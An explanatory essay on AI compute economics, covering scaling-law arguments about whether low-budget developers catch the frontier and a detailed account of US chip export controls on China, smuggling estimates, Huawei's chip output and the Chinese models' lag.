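Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to matching the best models, because scaling laws imply diminishing returns. Reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove, falls towards zero as effective compute grows. A large developer's lead in loss can never exceed the small developer's reducible loss, so the lead must eventually shrink if compute keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. This holds even if the large developer spends an ever larger multiple of the small one's budget.

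The scaling law as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how quickly the gap in loss between developers with different budgets narrows. If one developer trains with Chinchilla's compute and another with 100 times as much, their reducible losses are 0.157 and 0.069, a gap of 0.088. If each developer's effective compute then grows 100-fold, the losses fall to 0.069 and 0.030, and the gap falls to 0.039. That growth would take about three years for a developer with a flat budget, whose effective compute grows 4.5× a year.

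A smaller gap in loss may not mean a smaller gap in what the models can do. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a 100-fold advantage in compute always raises a model's score by 1.6 points of log-odds. If the larger model scores 90% on a benchmark, the smaller one scores about 65%. If both are trained with 100 times as much compute, they score 98% and 90%. The gap narrows from 25 points to 8 because the benchmark has become too easy, and a harder one would separate the models again.

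Long tasks favour the large developer even more clearly. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete (its time horizon) grows as compute to the power 0.45. A developer with 100 times as much compute as a rival can therefore train an agent that completes tasks about eight times as long, however much compute the rival has. The open-weight lag also looks more serious by this measure. If time horizons double every three to four months, as recent estimates suggest, a model four months behind can handle tasks only about 40–50% as long.

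Small developers will probably catch up first on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as answering routine questions or transcribing speech. Once a model does such a task almost perfectly, a customer has little reason to pay for a larger one. The largest spenders could keep a valuable lead in research, software projects and other work where longer or harder tasks are worth more, even while the difference in loss shrinks.

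## Export controls and China's access to advanced chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. These export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on whether access to leading chips decides who trains frontier models. Their effect is hard to isolate because the rules have changed repeatedly and Chinese companies have smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Chinese companies also spend much less on computing than American companies, so they would probably have fewer chips even without the controls.

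### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, scores chips by *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Epoch AI's study of chip purchases measures performance in the same way. The H200, for example, scores 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

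Besides restricting chip sales, the October 2022 rules limited Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories and restricted exports of manufacturing equipment and design software, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, announced their own restrictions in 2023.

At first, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia therefore made the A800, a version of the A100 for China, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both matched the originals' arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips, which is a handicap when many chips share one model.

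In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rules. The new rules also covered chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 unless they were very slow for their size. Nvidia's next Chinese chip, the H20, scored just under 2,400.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Licence needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
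| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | its launch |
| B200 | about 2,500 | about 40,000 | 1,800 GB/s | 8 TB/s | its launch |

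The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. With a 70 GB model and a single user, it could produce up to 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. The 2023 rules therefore restricted training much more than the use of trained models.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 as well. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July.

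President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed its policy in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now decides case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, narrowly qualifies with a score of 20,800. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far above the limit.

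The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

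Sales have been small so far. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer. That was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If these were all H200s at $30,000 each, China received about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its forecast for the following quarter.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

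Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips located in other countries without breaking US rules. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report on the study, puts China's total, including rented chips, at 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Rented chips would account for over 40% of that increase.

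The US government moved to restrict this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. As of December 2026, the main rules are:

- **Sales to China:** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips. The bureau considers chips up to about the level of the H200 case by case.
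- **Data centres anywhere in the world:** Exporters need a licence if they know that a site will give a company with its headquarters or parent company in China access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. The same applies to about twenty other countries under US arms restrictions.
- **Countries with a high risk of smuggling:** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

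The rule also covers chips already in use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company. Operators that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

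The 12 million limit equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the estimated total for training GPT-4. If the government enforces the rule, a Chinese developer will need either a licensed supplier or many separate ones to train a frontier model abroad.

The November rule also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government had never enforced it.

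### How much compute reaches China

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate is based on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself.

Smuggling accounts for a large part of China's supply of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute.

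Epoch AI reached this range in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases of companies illegally sending chips to China, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

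The similarity of the two results is only moderately reassuring, because both rely on press investigations and some of the same cases. Two alleged schemes make up almost 90% of the documented total, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether investigators have found 10% or 80% of all smuggling. Trade statistics provide some separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

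### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, performs 10^15 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of an H100 from 2022. By this measure it is slower than Huawei's older 910C, which is about 76% as fast as an H100.

Manufacturing probably explains the step backwards. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950, and shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. A defect usually ruins a whole die, so a manufacturer with many defects gets more usable silicon from smaller dies.

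SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest patterns, so it prints such patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an opinion article by Heffernan, cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26% of SMIC's 7 nm dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. If these figures are right, TSMC gets about seven times as many working transistors from each wafer.

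High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 with memory from four sources:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

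Only about one in six of the 1.5 million chips uses HBM made in China. Together, the chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI expects this to bring Huawei little closer to Nvidia before 2030. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and gets almost 3 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 its lead in HBM should fall to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte should rise to 9 times because its chips are improving faster. Together, these leads give Nvidia an advantage of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM.

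This forecast depends heavily on how fast China can expand HBM production, and outsiders know little about Chinese factories. Huawei's plans are more ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists a chip planned for 2029 with 7.2 times the 8-bit speed of the 950. Speed would almost double every year, much faster than the long-run trend for AI chips. Even so, the 2029 chip would be less than half as fast as Nvidia's Rubin of 2026.

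Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while an Nvidia Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis calculates that the Huawei system has almost twice the 16-bit speed of the Nvidia rack, although each Huawei chip has only a third of the speed of a Blackwell GPU. Ascend chips also compare better when serving users. Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, offers less than a third of the arithmetic speed per dollar of Nvidia's B300 but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

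### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what these limits mean for a single site. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the site's power supply and number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, gives the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

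Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the Horinger site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which it compares to 7% of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The share is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for November. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

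Horinger is still large enough for a serious training run. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. Real utilisation would probably be lower. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. But the calculation suggests that a Chinese company could train one large model. Training several while also running experiments and serving customers is harder.

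### DeepSeek

People who argue that leading chips matter less than they seem to most often cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

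The two totals are consistent. The H800s could have performed about 10^25 16-bit operations in that time, so V3's training ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is normal for a large run. To reach that speed, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors for communication, partly because the H800's links were slow.

The $5.6 million covers only the rental value of the chips for the final run. It excludes staff and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs made up 10% to 23% of research and development compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research and development compute cost $24 million to $56 million in total. Buying the 2,048 chips with their servers and network would have cost around $100 million at H100 prices.

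V3 is also weak evidence about training without leading chips, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. V3's success is therefore better evidence of a gap in the first rules than of how a company copes with the later ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

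DeepSeek has since turned to Huawei for part of its computing. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The chips would equal about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. Delivery could take a while, because 160,000 is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

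Other Chinese companies may already be training large models on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

### How far Chinese models are behind

The Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind American ones, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the frontier's recent pace, that is 7 or 8 points on the index. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated in May were about four months behind the best closed ones.

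User ratings show a smaller difference. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which compared scores on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. A 39-point difference on Arena's scale means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. People mostly ask fairly ordinary questions on such websites, and both models may answer these well.

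The gap can be wider on harder and more specialised work. Heffernan also reports that the American and British governments assessed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of 2026, and found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

Chinese developers lag by only 6.5 months, although American developers have about 16 times as much training compute, partly because frontier developers increase their compute so quickly that even a large advantage amounts to little time. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, and a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of just over a year. The Institute for Progress similarly estimated 13 months. It attributes the difference between that and the 6.5-month lag to *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. China has rejected American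 accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously.

If the institute is right, Chinese developers owe part of their position to distilling American models. They could follow closely but would find it hard to take the lead, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy. However, the split between compute and distillation is only inferred from the effect the compute gap should have had. Better data or algorithms in China would give the same result in this calculation.

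### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that the controls keep China short of compute and that the shortage will increasingly affect what its models can do. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that the company cannot meet demand even within China.

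Critics think the controls mainly help Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the move to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, but Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Reuters reported that Chinese regulators told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

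It is harder to show that the controls caused this. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made self-reliance in semiconductors a priority before the first chip rules. China also limited imports of the H20 after the US had allowed them again. As long as memory and manufacturing limit Huawei's output, extra demand can't raise it much in the short run, but that demand could still bring in the money and experience that Huawei and its suppliers need to catch up in the 2030s.

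Critics also point out that Chinese developers can offset the controls with efficient methods, smuggled chips and rented ones. Efficient methods help less than they seem to, because American developers can adopt them too and use them with more compute. Smuggling and renting weaken the controls, but they are also evidence that leading chips matter. According to Epoch AI, buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for a smuggled server, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were nearly as good.

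Differences in spending may explain much of the compute gap. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the large American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and China's major companies about $102 billion. That ratio, 7.5 to 1, is close to the ratio of the two countries' shares of AI compute since 2022, which is about 7 to 1. The match could be a coincidence, since the figures cover different periods and buyers. Chinese companies might also spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted. Even so, it would be wrong to credit the controls with the whole gap.

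The November rule is a better test than anything so far, because it could cut off a large source of compute within months. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips and their models fall further behind over the next year or two, access to chips was probably keeping them close to the frontier. The effect would take time to appear, because developers will still release models they trained before the change. If the lag stays the same, that would support the critics, unless the developers had replaced the rented chips with smuggled ones or H200s.

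Judging roughly by the compute ratio, China's lag without distillation would rise from about a year to about 17 months if the American lead in training compute grew from 16-fold to 50-fold. To tell whether distillation was hiding the increase, researchers could compare Chinese and American models on new skills that American companies hadn't yet released to the public.

Two other observations would help settle whether the controls speed up Chinese chip-making. One is Huawei's output in 2028, which Epoch AI expects to be around 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory. A much higher share would mean that Chinese suppliers had overcome the memory shortage faster than expected. The other is whether Chinese companies still choose Ascend chips for training when they can buy H200s freely. If they do, relaxing the controls would no longer win back the market that Huang worried about losing.
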